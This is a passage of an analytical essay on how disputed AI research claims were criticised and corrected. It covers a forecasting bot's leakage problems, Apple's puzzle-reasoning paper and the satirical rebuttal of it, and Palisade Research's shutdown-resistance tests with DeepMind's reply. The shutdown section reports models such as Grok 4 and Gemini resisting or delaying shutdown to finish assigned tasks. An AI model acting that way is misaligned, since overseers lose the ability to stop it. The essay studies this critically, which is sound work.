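The Center had put the bot online for anyone to try, and people quickly collected strange answers. It gave Iran a 35 per cent chance of having a nuclear weapon before 2030 but only 30 per cent before 2040, although the later deadline includes the earlier one. It gave a 15 per cent chance that two Californian teams would meet in the basketball finals, although all the Californian teams play in the same half of the league and only one can reach the finals. When Alexander asked about Próspera, a small private city in Honduras, the bot gave a 35 per cent chance that it would have 1,000 inhabitants in 2027 and the same chance that it would have 100,000 in 2028.

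These answers make it hard to believe that the bot reasoned like a good forecaster, but a few odd questions can't refute an average over 177 ordinary ones. Phan and colleagues acknowledged that the bot's probabilities were sometimes inconsistent and that it did poorly on very recent events. They argued that researchers call image classifiers superhuman on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, even though doctored images can fool these classifiers. This is a fair answer to the basketball question, but it doesn't address the main objection, because the bot had only matched the crowd on its own test.

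Hendrycks said that he had run additional tests and was confident there had been no leakage. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reported this in his newsletter *AI #81* (2024), was inclined to trust him because so many sceptics were bound to check. But Mowshowitz thought that the bot's reasoning did not look superhuman, and he noted that the economist Robin Hanson would bet against the result replicating. Metaculus staff invited Hendrycks to enter the bot in a tournament on events that had not yet happened, so the answers could not leak, and promised to pay for the computing.

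The Center did not withdraw the claim. In June 2026 its web page still had the original title, called the bot superhuman and carried no correction. The LessWrong version is slightly more careful. It leaves out "superhuman" when it introduces "an AI forecasting bot", and says that the bot is superhuman "in a similar sense" to crowds. It isn't clear whether someone toned this version down after the criticism or the two differed from the start.

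One commenter on LessWrong was annoyed that Hendrycks had left the thread up after the first objections, when it had 450,000 views, and expected the affair to damage AI safety's reputation. Another replied that researchers deserve more than a day to consider criticism, and thought that peer review rarely works as well or as quickly as the critics had. A third pointed out that with peer review the public would never have seen the claim. The last two were probably both right about peer review. The critics needed four days to find the main weaknesses, but by then the announcement had reached most of its audience, as announcements usually do before any correction. The technology site The Decoder had also repeated the claim in *CAIS claims their AI forecaster "FiveThirtyNine" beats human experts*.

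### From comments to a preprint

The following year, a preprint from researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025), examined how tests on past events go wrong. The researchers cite FutureSearch's post, Gwern's comment and Halawi's thread, each with its web address, and thank Gwern for feedback.

They also collected evidence, which the commenters had mostly not done. To test Gwern's idea about rankings, they searched for "jan 6" with a cutoff before 2020 and got results about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's virology institute. For comparison, they searched for "June 18", the date of the Battle of Waterloo but of no comparable recent event, and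 found largely unbiased results.

The researchers also tested Halawi's point about the cutoff. GPT-4o initially answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When they told it that its knowledge cutoff was November 2023, it gave the right date, 15 November. They admitted that this might have been a lucky guess, because newspapers in October had discussed a November visit.

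Paleka and colleagues also found kinds of leakage that had not come up in the 2024 argument. One comes from the choice of questions. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the question was settled by 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in Halawi's own preprint had a similar flaw. A bot may also find the crowd's forecast online and copy it, in which case matching the crowd proves little.

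They acknowledged that the Center's code filtered out articles that obviously contained later information, but explained that such a filter can itself help the bot. If an article made a wrong prediction and its publisher later updated it, the filter removes the article, and the bot never sees the misleading evidence that human forecasters had to deal with. They also said they had no proof that these flaws had inflated anyone's results.

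The preprint cites Halawi's thread for the cutoff problem but not for the failed replication. The failed replication is the strongest evidence against the bot, and its source is therefore still a thread that Halawi could delete, although a LessWrong reader copied the main figures into a comment. The Center's technical report is not much better preserved. FutureSearch and Paleka's team both had to link to a file on Google Drive, which, unlike arXiv, keeps no public record of earlier versions.

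### AI forecasting since 2024

FutureSearch's low opinion of AI forecasters held up for about a year. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) tested newer models on 464 Metaculus questions. The models appeared to beat the crowd but fell well short of experts. That October, Wilson and johnbash (2025) reported in *Q2 AI Benchmark Results* that professional forecasters still clearly outperformed the bots in Metaculus's tournament.

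By July 2026, the superforecasters' lead over AI systems had almost gone. ForecastBench is a continuing test that asks only about future events, so the answers can't be in any model's training data, as the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, explains in *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems' performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events.

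The Forecasting Research Institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depended on a statistical extrapolation. It planned to collect new ones in the autumn. In *Ben Stewart's quick takes*, Ben Stewart pointed out that the top systems on ForecastBench have access to the human crowd's forecasts, and said he would be very disappointed if much of their performance came from copying them.

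Results from direct contests are similar. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, humans took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Alexander, who had doubted FiveThirtyNine in 2024, concluded in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the best bots and the best humans were too close to tell apart. The professionals were still slightly ahead on Metaculus's own scale that July, and he estimated from the trend that the bots would catch up around the end of the year. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits how accurate any forecaster can be and people are already close to that limit. Alexander generally disagrees with them but had found no decisive refutation of this prediction.

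FutureSearch now sells an AI superforecaster. Its chief executive, Dan Schwarz, co-wrote the 2024 critique with three others. In an interview in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he said AI was at least competitive with humans, and even with teams of them. He again has a commercial interest, this time in the opposite conclusion, but tournament results largely support him. Silver's estimate of 15 or 20 years now looks much too long.

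## A flawed rebuttal that went viral: Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

Apple's June 2025 paper on AI reasoning is about capabilities, not alignment. It belongs among these disputes because its best-known refutation was partly wrong and many people shared it without checking it. The preprint is dated 7 June and the refutation 10 June, a lag of about three days.

### Four puzzles and a collapse

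*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested how well reasoning models perform as problems get harder. The Apple researchers distrusted the usual mathematics tests because models may have seen the questions in training. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better in 2025. The researchers therefore used four puzzles that they could make larger step by step.

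- Tower of Hanoi. The solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a stopover. Only one disk may move at a time, and never onto a smaller one.
- Checker Jumping. Red and blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space.
- River Crossing. Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
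- Blocks World. The solver restacks blocks into a given order.

The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list. One illegal move meant failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt, including their thinking.

On small puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point the reasoning models also began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had plenty left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Claude almost always solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11 moves.

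The paper's limitations section describes the puzzles as a narrow slice of reasoning tasks, but its title refers to thinking in general, and many readers applied the findings that broadly. VentureBeat quoted a widely shared X post in which the founder of a writing tool said that reasoning models "just memorize patterns really well". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, thought the paper cast serious doubt on whether these models could ever reach general intelligence on their own.

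### A comment by "C. Opus"

The refutation was a short arXiv preprint, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Its first author was "C. Opus, Anthropic", meaning the model Claude Opus 4, and its second was Alex Lawsen, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI risk research. The text itself had a catchier title, "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking".

The comment's three main objections were that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, that the larger Tower of Hanoi answers were too long for the models to write out, and that automatic scoring couldn't distinguish a failure to reason from a practical limit. It also reported that several models did well on the Tower of Hanoi when asked for a program that generates the moves.

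People who disliked Apple's conclusion shared the comment widely on X, and the press covered it within days. Lawsen then wrote in an essay that he had meant it as a joke. According to The Decoder, he had not expected it to spread and found the experience "kind of scary". Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying he realised he had "messed up" when a researcher told him that reviewers regularly see conference submissions of about this quality, so his satire looked like an ordinary paper.

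The joke did contain real arguments, however, and they need checking whatever its author intended.

### River crossings with no solution

The objection about River Crossing is correct. Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for puzzles with two or three pairs, and a three-person boat for puzzles with more. Under the rules, six or more pairs can't cross in a three-person boat, yet the scoring counted every attempt as a failure, so a model that correctly called the puzzle impossible would have scored zero.

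In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues drop all puzzles with six or more pairs. They never plainly say that these were impossible, only that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size because the best boat would hold four. They argue that the main result survives because the models mostly failed from three pairs upwards. Three pairs can cross in 11 moves, and Claude typically made its first mistake by the fourth move. Including impossible puzzles was a serious mistake, but the defence is sound because the collapse had already happened at sizes that do have solutions.

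A follow-up preprint, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), repeated the test using only solvable puzzles and found that models could solve them with more than 100 pairs. Puzzles of that size need a boat for at least four, which allows an easy method. One pair stays with the boat and ferries the other pairs across one at a time. Everyone is always with their own agent, so no rule is ever broken. Success with 100 pairs therefore shows that a model can find and repeat a simple routine, but it doesn't explain why the models Apple tested failed with three pairs and a boat for two.

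### How many tokens does the Tower of Hanoi need?

To move n disks, a solver first moves the top n − 1 out of the way, then moves the largest, then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one:

Moves = 2ⁿ − 1

With 8 disks that is 255 moves, and with 15 it is 32,767. The comment assumed about five tokens per move, so a full answer should need about 5 × (2ⁿ − 1) tokens. But it squared the number of moves:

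Tokens ≈ 5 × (2ⁿ − 1)² + a constant

The next table compares the two calculations without the constant. It also gives the total at ten tokens per move, which is probably more realistic, because every move in Apple's format contains three numbers plus commas and brackets.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 5 per move | Tokens at 10 per move | Comment's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 315 | 630 | 19,845 |
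| 7 | 127 | 635 | 1,270 | 80,645 |
| 8 | 255 | 1,275 | 2,550 | 325,125 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 5,115 | 10,230 | 5,232,645 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 20,475 | 40,950 | 83,845,125 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 40,955 | 81,910 | 335,462,405 |

Under a limit of 64,000 tokens, a model could write out the answer for 12 or 13 disks. The comment put the maximum at 7 or 8, and its objection looked decisive because the models Apple tested collapsed at just that size. But the comment's own formula gives a maximum of 6, since 7 disks would need 80,645 tokens.

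The squaring had some basis. Apple instructed the models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a possible solution in their thinking. A model that rewrote its whole list after every move would need a number of tokens that grows with the square of the number of moves, though only about half as many as the formula gives, or about 163,000 for 8 disks. But DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 per cent of the 8-disk puzzles within its 64,000 tokens, so it can't have been rewriting the whole list after every move.

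Where the models made mistakes also counts against the objection. With 8 disks, the models Apple tested typically made their first wrong move around move 40 or 50 of 255. With 10 disks, the first wrong move typically came within about the first 100 of 1,023. Writing out 100 moves takes perhaps 1,000 tokens, so the models went wrong long before they reached their token limit.

The objection does hold for the largest puzzles. At ten tokens per move, the solution for 13 disks exceeds the output limit. The limit also includes thinking, so a model that drafts the full list before answering would run out at 12. Shojaee and colleagues removed everything above 12 disks from the revised paper. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* tested the output limit more directly by letting models solve the puzzle a few steps at a time. They still had trouble at around 8 disks, so the length of the answer can't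 be the whole explanation.

### Small errors over many moves

A better version of the length objection is about accuracy. Suppose a model solves half of all 7-disk puzzles, which take 127 moves. Apple reports success rates above 50 per cent on puzzles of about that length. If the chance of a mistake on each move stayed the same, the model would solve about 25 per cent of the 8-disk puzzles and 6 per cent of the 9-disk ones. R1 solved 18.2 per cent with 8 disks and collapsed at 9. Much of the apparently sudden breakdown could therefore come from small errors adding up over more moves.

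A constant error rate probably doesn't fully explain the failures. At that rate, the first mistake in a failed 8-disk attempt would come around move 100 on average, about twice as late as Apple observed. The models seem to have made more mistakes per move on the larger puzzle.

Shojaee and colleagues answered a narrower criticism, that the collapse came from the random way in which models choose their words. They reran R1 at temperature zero, which removes this randomness. R1 still collapsed, and on the Tower of Hanoi it did so one disk earlier than before. This rules out random word choice as the main cause, but a model with no randomness can still make mistakes that add up over hundreds of moves.

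### Does a program count as a solution?

The comment's experiment with programs shows that models could produce a method for solving the puzzle. Lawrence Chan of the evaluation group METR made the same argument more carefully on LessWrong, as The Decoder reported. A model that can't write out a solution of more than 32,000 moves can instantly write a script that does, and Chan saw this as a kind of understanding. He also read the drop in thinking on hard puzzles as a sensible response to the likelihood of error when listing thousands of moves by hand.

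*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025), by researchers at the drug company Pfizer, made a similar argument. It praised the Apple team's rigour but argued that artefacts of the experiment had confounded the team's conclusion. It described the collapse as an "agentic gap" between models that can only write text and models that can also use tools.

Apple's team replied that it wanted to measure reasoning rather than right answers. Similarly, a teacher who assigns integrals to be done by hand already knows the answers, and a student who used software would miss the point of the exercise. The team also noted that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so a model could reproduce one from memory. That is a good reason not to count the program as proof of reasoning, but it is a weaker defense of the broader claim in the paper's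 title, since people also use programs when a task needs thousands of identical steps.

The finding that giving models the algorithm didn't help is among the paper's most interesting, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. A critic had suggested that models have already memorized the Tower of Hanoi algorithm, so including it in the prompt would make no difference. Shojaee and colleagues responded by repeating the test on Checker Jumping, got the same result, and concluded that models fail even when they only have to carry out given steps. But the algorithm in their Checker Jumping prompt is a trial-and-error search, which tries each possible move and backs up when it gets stuck, so a model that follows it still has to search for the solution. The prompts also say only that the model "can" use the algorithm.

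### What Apple changed

The revised paper has a new appendix, "Response to Main Criticisms", which thanks the research community and goes through five objections. This is more open than the revision of "Hot Mess", which doesn't mention the criticism. But the appendix refers only to "some critics" or "the critic", and the reference list doesn't include Lawsen's comment, so readers aren't told where to find the objections.

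The team also toned down the abstract slightly. It originally ended with "raising crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities", but the new version omits "crucial" and "true". In September 2026, Apple's web page for the paper still had the old wording. Both versions include the claim of a "complete accuracy collapse".

### How far the correction travelled

Lawsen corrected the comment too. The first abstract stated that the Tower of Hanoi tests "systematically exceed" the models' output limits at the points where the models failed. The abstract on arXiv now says only that the tests "risk exceeding" those limits. With this change, Lawsen conceded most of the objection, but a paper index still listed the first abstract in 2026, under Opus and Lawsen (2025), and someone who finds the paper there will read the original claim.

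The trade site RCR Wireless presented the comment as Anthropic's answer to Apple in *Anthropic fires back* (Blackman, 2025). Blackman later added a note explaining who really wrote the comment and that Lawsen called it a joke. He kept the headline, with an asterisk after the company's name, and wrote that the arguments were unchanged. The note doesn't correct the arithmetic. The article also describes the impossible puzzle as taking six people across in a boat for three, but the comment was about six pairs. Six people make only three pairs, who can easily cross in such a boat.

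In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus called the comment an "error-ridden joke" and complained that people were still circulating it as a serious rebuttal. An earlier essay of his disputing the comment's main claim had about 90,000 readers, so the correction reached a large audience. Marcus also had a stake, since he saw Apple's result as confirming an argument he had been making since 1998. He dismissed the remaining objections as nitpicking, although Apple's team later removed the River Crossing puzzles that the comment had rightly criticised. Readers who learned only that the comment was a joke could easily have dismissed its best argument too.

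In November 2025, five months after Lawsen's explanation, a machine-learning journal club in Austin discussed the comment and mistakenly attributed it to Anthropic researchers. Shin (2025) published the club's summary, *The Illusion of Thinking*, on 20 November and added a prominent correction six days later, after a colleague at Anthropic pointed out the mistake. Shin left the original discussion in place and still thought the comment had a legitimate point that a test should distinguish a model that can't solve a puzzle from one that decides to stop.

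## Do models resist being shut down? DeepMind's reply to Palisade Research

In May 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, reported that some models did not comply with a shutdown that would have interrupted their task. Some readers took this as a sign of self-preservation. Clark (2025) covered the finding on 26 May in issue 414 of the AI newsletter *Import AI*, commenting that increasingly smart systems "really want to preserve themselves".

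Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, published the refutation as a forum post titled *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* A forum comment linked to it on 25 August 2025, so it appeared at most about three months after Palisade's claim. The post reports a new experiment. Nobody in the later discussion disputed its numbers, but people disagreed about which claim they refute.

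Both sides had a stake in how the finding was interpreted. DeepMind had an interest in a harmless explanation because its Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models Palisade had reported on. Palisade used the finding in a fundraising appeal that December, listing the newspapers and broadcasters that had covered it.

### How DeepMind ran the test

The model has to solve a series of maths problems and submit all the answers at the end. It runs a command to request each problem. The third time, it also receives a notice that the next request will shut it down. If it carries on as instructed, it will be shut down before it can submit its answers.

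Palisade had not yet released its code, so Rajamanoharan and Nanda rebuilt this setting from published transcripts. They checked that Palisade's instructions also produced strong resistance in their version.

The DeepMind researchers counted a model as compliant only if its next action was to request another problem and so trigger the shutdown. If it first looked around, saved its work or tried to submit early, they counted the run as a failure, even if the model then let the shutdown happen. Palisade counted only successful interference with the shutdown. The two sets of rates are therefore not comparable, and DeepMind's compliance rate of 7 per cent doesn't mean that Gemini resisted the shutdown in the other 93 per cent of runs.

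| Version of the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro (1,000 runs each) | o3 and o4-mini (500 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% complied | Not reported |
| Warning that a shutdown may come and the model must allow it | 84% complied | Not reported |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% complied | No attempt to avoid shutdown |
| Same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% complied | No attempt to avoid shutdown |
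| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% complied | 100% complied |

Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish its main task, or at least not lose its progress. After reading this, the researchers rewrote the instructions to give shutdown explicit priority, and compliance rose from 84 to 100 per cent.

The new instructions also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes taken no action as a way of accepting a shutdown. Some of its apparent disobedience was therefore a mistaken attempt to obey. Because DeepMind made both changes at once, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

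Rajamanoharan and Nanda had written the new wording for Gemini and might have fitted it too closely to that model's quirks, so they also tested it on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. It worked just as well on both.

### What a perfect score can rule out

A model that never resists in the test may still resist occasionally. If it does so with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing no resistance in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives a rough upper limit on p:

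(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The limit is 0.3 per cent for 1,000 runs and 0.6 per cent for 500. Google DeepMind acknowledges that more runs might reveal some resistance, and that a modified environment might bring it back.

A participant in a one-week project sprint run by BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, repeated part of the test in December 2025. With Palisade's instructions, o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15 per cent of 100 runs, and with DeepMind-style instructions it never did. This confirms that the wording has a large effect. But with only 100 runs, the true rate of resistance under DeepMind-style instructions could still be up to 3 per cent.

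The most convincing evidence against a strong survival drive is the control in the last row of the table. Nobody told the models in that control that shutdown had priority, so clear instructions could not have outweighed such a drive. The models still complied once their work was done, whereas a model with a strong aversion to being switched off should have resisted.

DeepMind added the threat of being wiped and replaced only to the clarified instructions, under which every model already complied, so the result shows that the threat doesn't override a clear order, but not whether it makes a difference when the order is unclear. Palisade's tests suggest that it might. According to Barry (2025), in *AI Shows Evidence Of Self-Preservation Behavior*, a mailing-list summary of a press article from that October, resistance increased when the models were told they would never run again. That could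 reflect a mild preference for survival, or the more dramatic wording may have made the scene seem more like a puzzle. DeepMind accepts in its post that both sets of results don't rule out such a preference, but considers this environment too noisy to measure it.

### Palisade's objections

Palisade published follow-up tests while Rajamanoharan and Nanda were still preparing their post, and released a full preprint in September. On 16 September Jeffrey Ladish, who co-wrote the preprint, and Rohin Shah, who had suggested the DeepMind study, discussed the matter on X.

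The dispute resurfaced on LessWrong after Palisade posted its fundraising appeal there on 18 December. A comment the next day linked to the DeepMind post. In a reply apparently from the same discussion, a Palisade researcher objected to calling DeepMind's work a "negative result". The researcher had talked to Nanda, and both thought the behaviour came substantially from something like a drive to complete the task. The researcher wrote that Palisade had never attributed it to a general survival motivation, so DeepMind had falsified a hypothesis Palisade didn't hold.

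The record mostly supports this. Scholars citing the preprint in 2026 gave its title as *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. Palisade Research's appeal describes models that resist "in order to continue pursuing their goals" and that "go hard" at tasks. But Palisade's publicity made the other reading easy. Its thread on X linked the result to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro about "basic AI drives", one of which is to avoid being shut down. Omohundro argued that a machine would avoid shutdown because it can't achieve its goals when switched off. That argument is consistent with Palisade's later denial, but readers who don't know it could easily take "drive" to mean a survival instinct.

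Palisade also objected that similar instructions had not removed the behaviour in every model. The philosophy paper *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the figures from Palisade's preprint. When the user's message told the models to allow a shutdown, GPT-5 resisted in none of the runs and o3 in 2 per cent, but xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 72 per cent. Clarifying that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task reduced Grok 4's rate only to 67 per cent. The rate was 2 per cent when the instruction said that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

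Palisade is therefore right that resistance did not disappear everywhere. This doesn't contradict DeepMind, which reported no tests of Grok 4 and did not claim that its instructions would work in general. DeepMind also tried Palisade's clarified wordings in its own environment and found them less effective than the wordings DeepMind had written. The fall from 72 to 2 per cent further supports DeepMind's main point, that the wording largely determines the outcome.

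Another finding is harder to explain by ambiguity alone. In a separate LessWrong discussion, a Palisade employee pointed out that resistance increased when the team moved the instruction from the user's message to the developer's. Developers' instructions are supposed to take precedence over users', so the move should have made the priority clearer.

The employee also pointed out that Gemini sometimes reasoned that the maths was too easy to be the real challenge, so the shutdown notice must be the challenge. Palisade had tried harder problems, and they made almost no difference. DeepMind reported that, without the warning, Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33 per cent of non-compliant runs. With the warning, non-compliance was much rarer, but the share of non-compliant runs with this reasoning rose to 89 per cent. A second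 copy of Gemini classified the reasoning, and people checked a sample. These figures don't establish that the reasoning caused the non-compliance, because a model's stated reasons are not always the causes of what it does.

Palisade Research again found resistance to shutdown in its February 2026 report on a robot. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it, according to Palisade's publication list.

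### Is it reassuring that the task came first?

Several people who commented on the DeepMind post accepted the experiment but did not find it reassuring. They were worried about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate aims because those aims help with almost any goal. Staying switched on is the standard example. On this view, a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths is doing what the theory predicts, even if it does not value survival for its own sake.

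One commenter suggested an alternative to the "ambiguity" explanation, in which the model recognises that a shutdown would hinder its goal but for now gives explicit instructions more weight. Both explanations predict that clearly stating which instruction takes priority will restore compliance, so the rise from 84 to 100 per cent doesn't show which is correct.

One of the post's authors answered by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it would prevent the model from finishing a specific task. In the general kind, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever its task. The author thought the narrow kind and instruction-following fully explained the data without the general kind.

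The commenter didn't think the distinction mattered much for risk, because an AI could work out in every session that staying on is useful, and the effect would be about the same as if it had a permanent drive to stay on. The author considered the distinction crucial, because if people can set a model's goals through instructions, they can also give it constraints that take priority over those goals. The commenter had already doubted this kind of remedy in their first comment, arguing that explicit instructions can probably fix individual cases, but that trying to cover every harmful shortcut in the prompt is unlikely to work in the long term.

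Another participant predicted that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would not stop the behaviour in this test. The author agreed, saying the model doesn't know what the user intends in such a strange situation. When someone suggested replacing the maths task with a goal instilled by further training, an author expected shutdown resistance to be stronger. They reported no experiments testing these predictions.

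A reader and an author also disagreed about how ambiguous the original warning had been. The reader compared it to telling someone taking a maths quiz to give up their pen if anybody comes to take it. Most people would not hide the pen. The author preferred the analogy of an escape room, where a player who hears that picking up the key will end the game might assume that this is part of the puzzle. Gemini's written reasoning supports the escape room analogy, at least for the runs that still failed after the warning. But the warning plainly said that the model must allow the shutdown, so it left little ambiguity.

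DeepMind has the better case about motives, since the experiment gives no good reason to believe the models have a survival drive. But the commenters are right about risk, because an agent that keeps working when somebody tries to stop it can do the same damage whatever its reason. DeepMind calls the original observation "a legitimate concern" but classifies it as a risk of accidents rather than of a model pursuing its own agenda. Developers who accept that classification will look first at which instructions take priority over others, while those who expect goal-directed behaviour to grow with training will want to change the training.

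### What readers thought the experiment had refuted

The experiment showed that this one test does not justify inferring a strong survival drive. It did reproduce the observation that models sometimes put a task ahead of a shutdown instruction, although some of the failures counted under the strict measure were harmless.

Nanda gave a wider audience a shorter summary in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. He described work on a model "seemingly acting to preserve itself" and said that his team had discovered "it was just really confused". The post is more careful and doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive. On LessWrong, a critic of pessimistic predictions about AI then cited the work as evidence against the broader claim that capable systems tend to resist correction. The Palisade employee who brought up the developer's message replied to this critic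 and called the summary badly oversimplified. Results from three models in one artificial setting aren't enough to settle whether capable systems tend to resist correction.

The original misreading also persisted. The October article that Barry summarised still presented the behaviour as self-preservation, although it mentioned critics who blamed ambiguous prompts. At a US House hearing, Scott Perry cited Palisade's research as showing that AI had sometimes put "its goals" ahead of those of the people who wrote the code. In this test, the goal that competed with the shutdown was finishing the maths problems that the user had assigned.

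### A forum post as evidence in philosophy

In a June 2026 paper, Thorstad asks whether the difficulty of shutting down AI systems supports the belief that they threaten humanity's existence. One argument for that belief is that current models resist shutdown in experiments, so future models will probably resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, unless developers do something substantial to prevent it. Thorstad accepts that current models resist shutdown in experiments but thinks this evidence falls far short of supporting the conclusion about future models.

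He gives four reasons. Palisade's test involved no significant harm, it was a single study of a single task, and most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4, one of thirteen models. The fourth is the DeepMind experiment. He cites the post by its authors' names in the text and lists it in his references with its Alignment Forum address, as he would a preprint. Such citations are one of several ways an informal refutation can enter the academic record.

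Thorstad's account of the experiment differs from the post in two respects. He attributes full compliance to telling the models how to shut down (by continuing to request problems), whereas the post emphasises that shutdown took priority. He also treats the threat of being wiped and replaced as a reason for the request, and infers that models comply when both the request and the reasons are clear. The post added the threat to make compliance harder, and compliance was already 100 per cent without it, so the experiment provides no evidence that giving reasons helps.

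More importantly, he uses the DeepMind result to weaken Palisade's findings without mentioning that DeepMind reported no tests of Grok 4, the model he has just identified as the main problem. But his first three reasons don't depend on DeepMind's post, and they are enough to show that we can't infer catastrophe from experiments with maths problems.

Thorstad reports only part of Palisade's side. He gives the preprint's figures, which show that Grok 4 still resisted somewhat under explicit instructions, but he leaves out the replies on LessWrong. In those replies, Palisade denied that it had ever claimed a survival drive and reported that Nanda agreed about task completion. The omission does little harm to his argument, because he doesn't accuse Palisade of claiming such a drive. He and Palisade's staff find the basic result unsurprising for much the same reason, which is that the models had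 a task to complete and a shutdown would interrupt it.

A broader review that autumn was also cautious. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They judged self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that some evidence supports it but has serious weaknesses, not that it is unlikely. They found that this evidence was limited to narrow experiments, few studies or both.

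## Contrast-consistent search: from forum posts to a preprint

Thorstad took the results of DeepMind's shutdown post as they stood. In 2023, another team at Google had developed forum criticism of contrast-consistent search (CCS) into a preprint with a proof and new experiments. CCS is a method for finding out what a language model "knows" even when its answers are wrong.

Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search in December 2022. R. Huben listed reservations in a forum post that month, but the first critique with extensive new experiments was Fabien Roger's post of 13 March 2023, about three months after the paper. Scott Emmons posted another critique in May, and the preprint followed in December, a year after the original paper.

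### How CCS works

A model trained on human text may repeat human mistakes, and people who rate its answers can't correct errors they don't notice. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore tried to use a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text), rather than its outputs, to identify which statements are true. They gave their method no correct answers to learn from.

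1. Take a yes/no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). Exactly one of the two texts is true.
2. Give both texts to the model and record its activations at the end of each.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No". This is meant to remove the effect of the words themselves, so that the main remaining difference is between true and false.
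4. Train a probe, a simple formula p that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1. The number is supposed to be the probability that the text is true.

Training adjusts the probe to make this quantity, averaged over all questions, as small as possible:

Loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The squared bracket penalizes inconsistency, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this by answering 0.5 to everything, so the other term favors confidence by pushing one of the two probabilities towards 0. If a probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, its loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Answering 0.5 to both gives a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

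The loss is 0 for both a perfect probe and its exact opposite, so it can't distinguish truth from falsehood. Burns and colleagues tried both readings of each probe on the test questions and reported the better one. This uses a little information from the correct answers, and no probe's reported accuracy can fall below 50 per cent.

### The claimed accuracy and the hopes

CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy on the test questions. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 per cent, after an adjustment that made them choose each answer equally often. To estimate a ceiling, Burns and colleagues also trained a probe on the correct answers, and it reached 83.7 per cent.

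The abstract reports an average gain of four points over six models, but the average covers only five. Burns and colleagues had a fair reason to leave out the model T0, because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. Including T0 lowers the gain to about one point.

The test closest to the method's purpose began each prompt with incorrectly answered questions, to induce the model to give more wrong answers. This did not work on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS's accuracy on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The result was encouraging but came mainly from one model.

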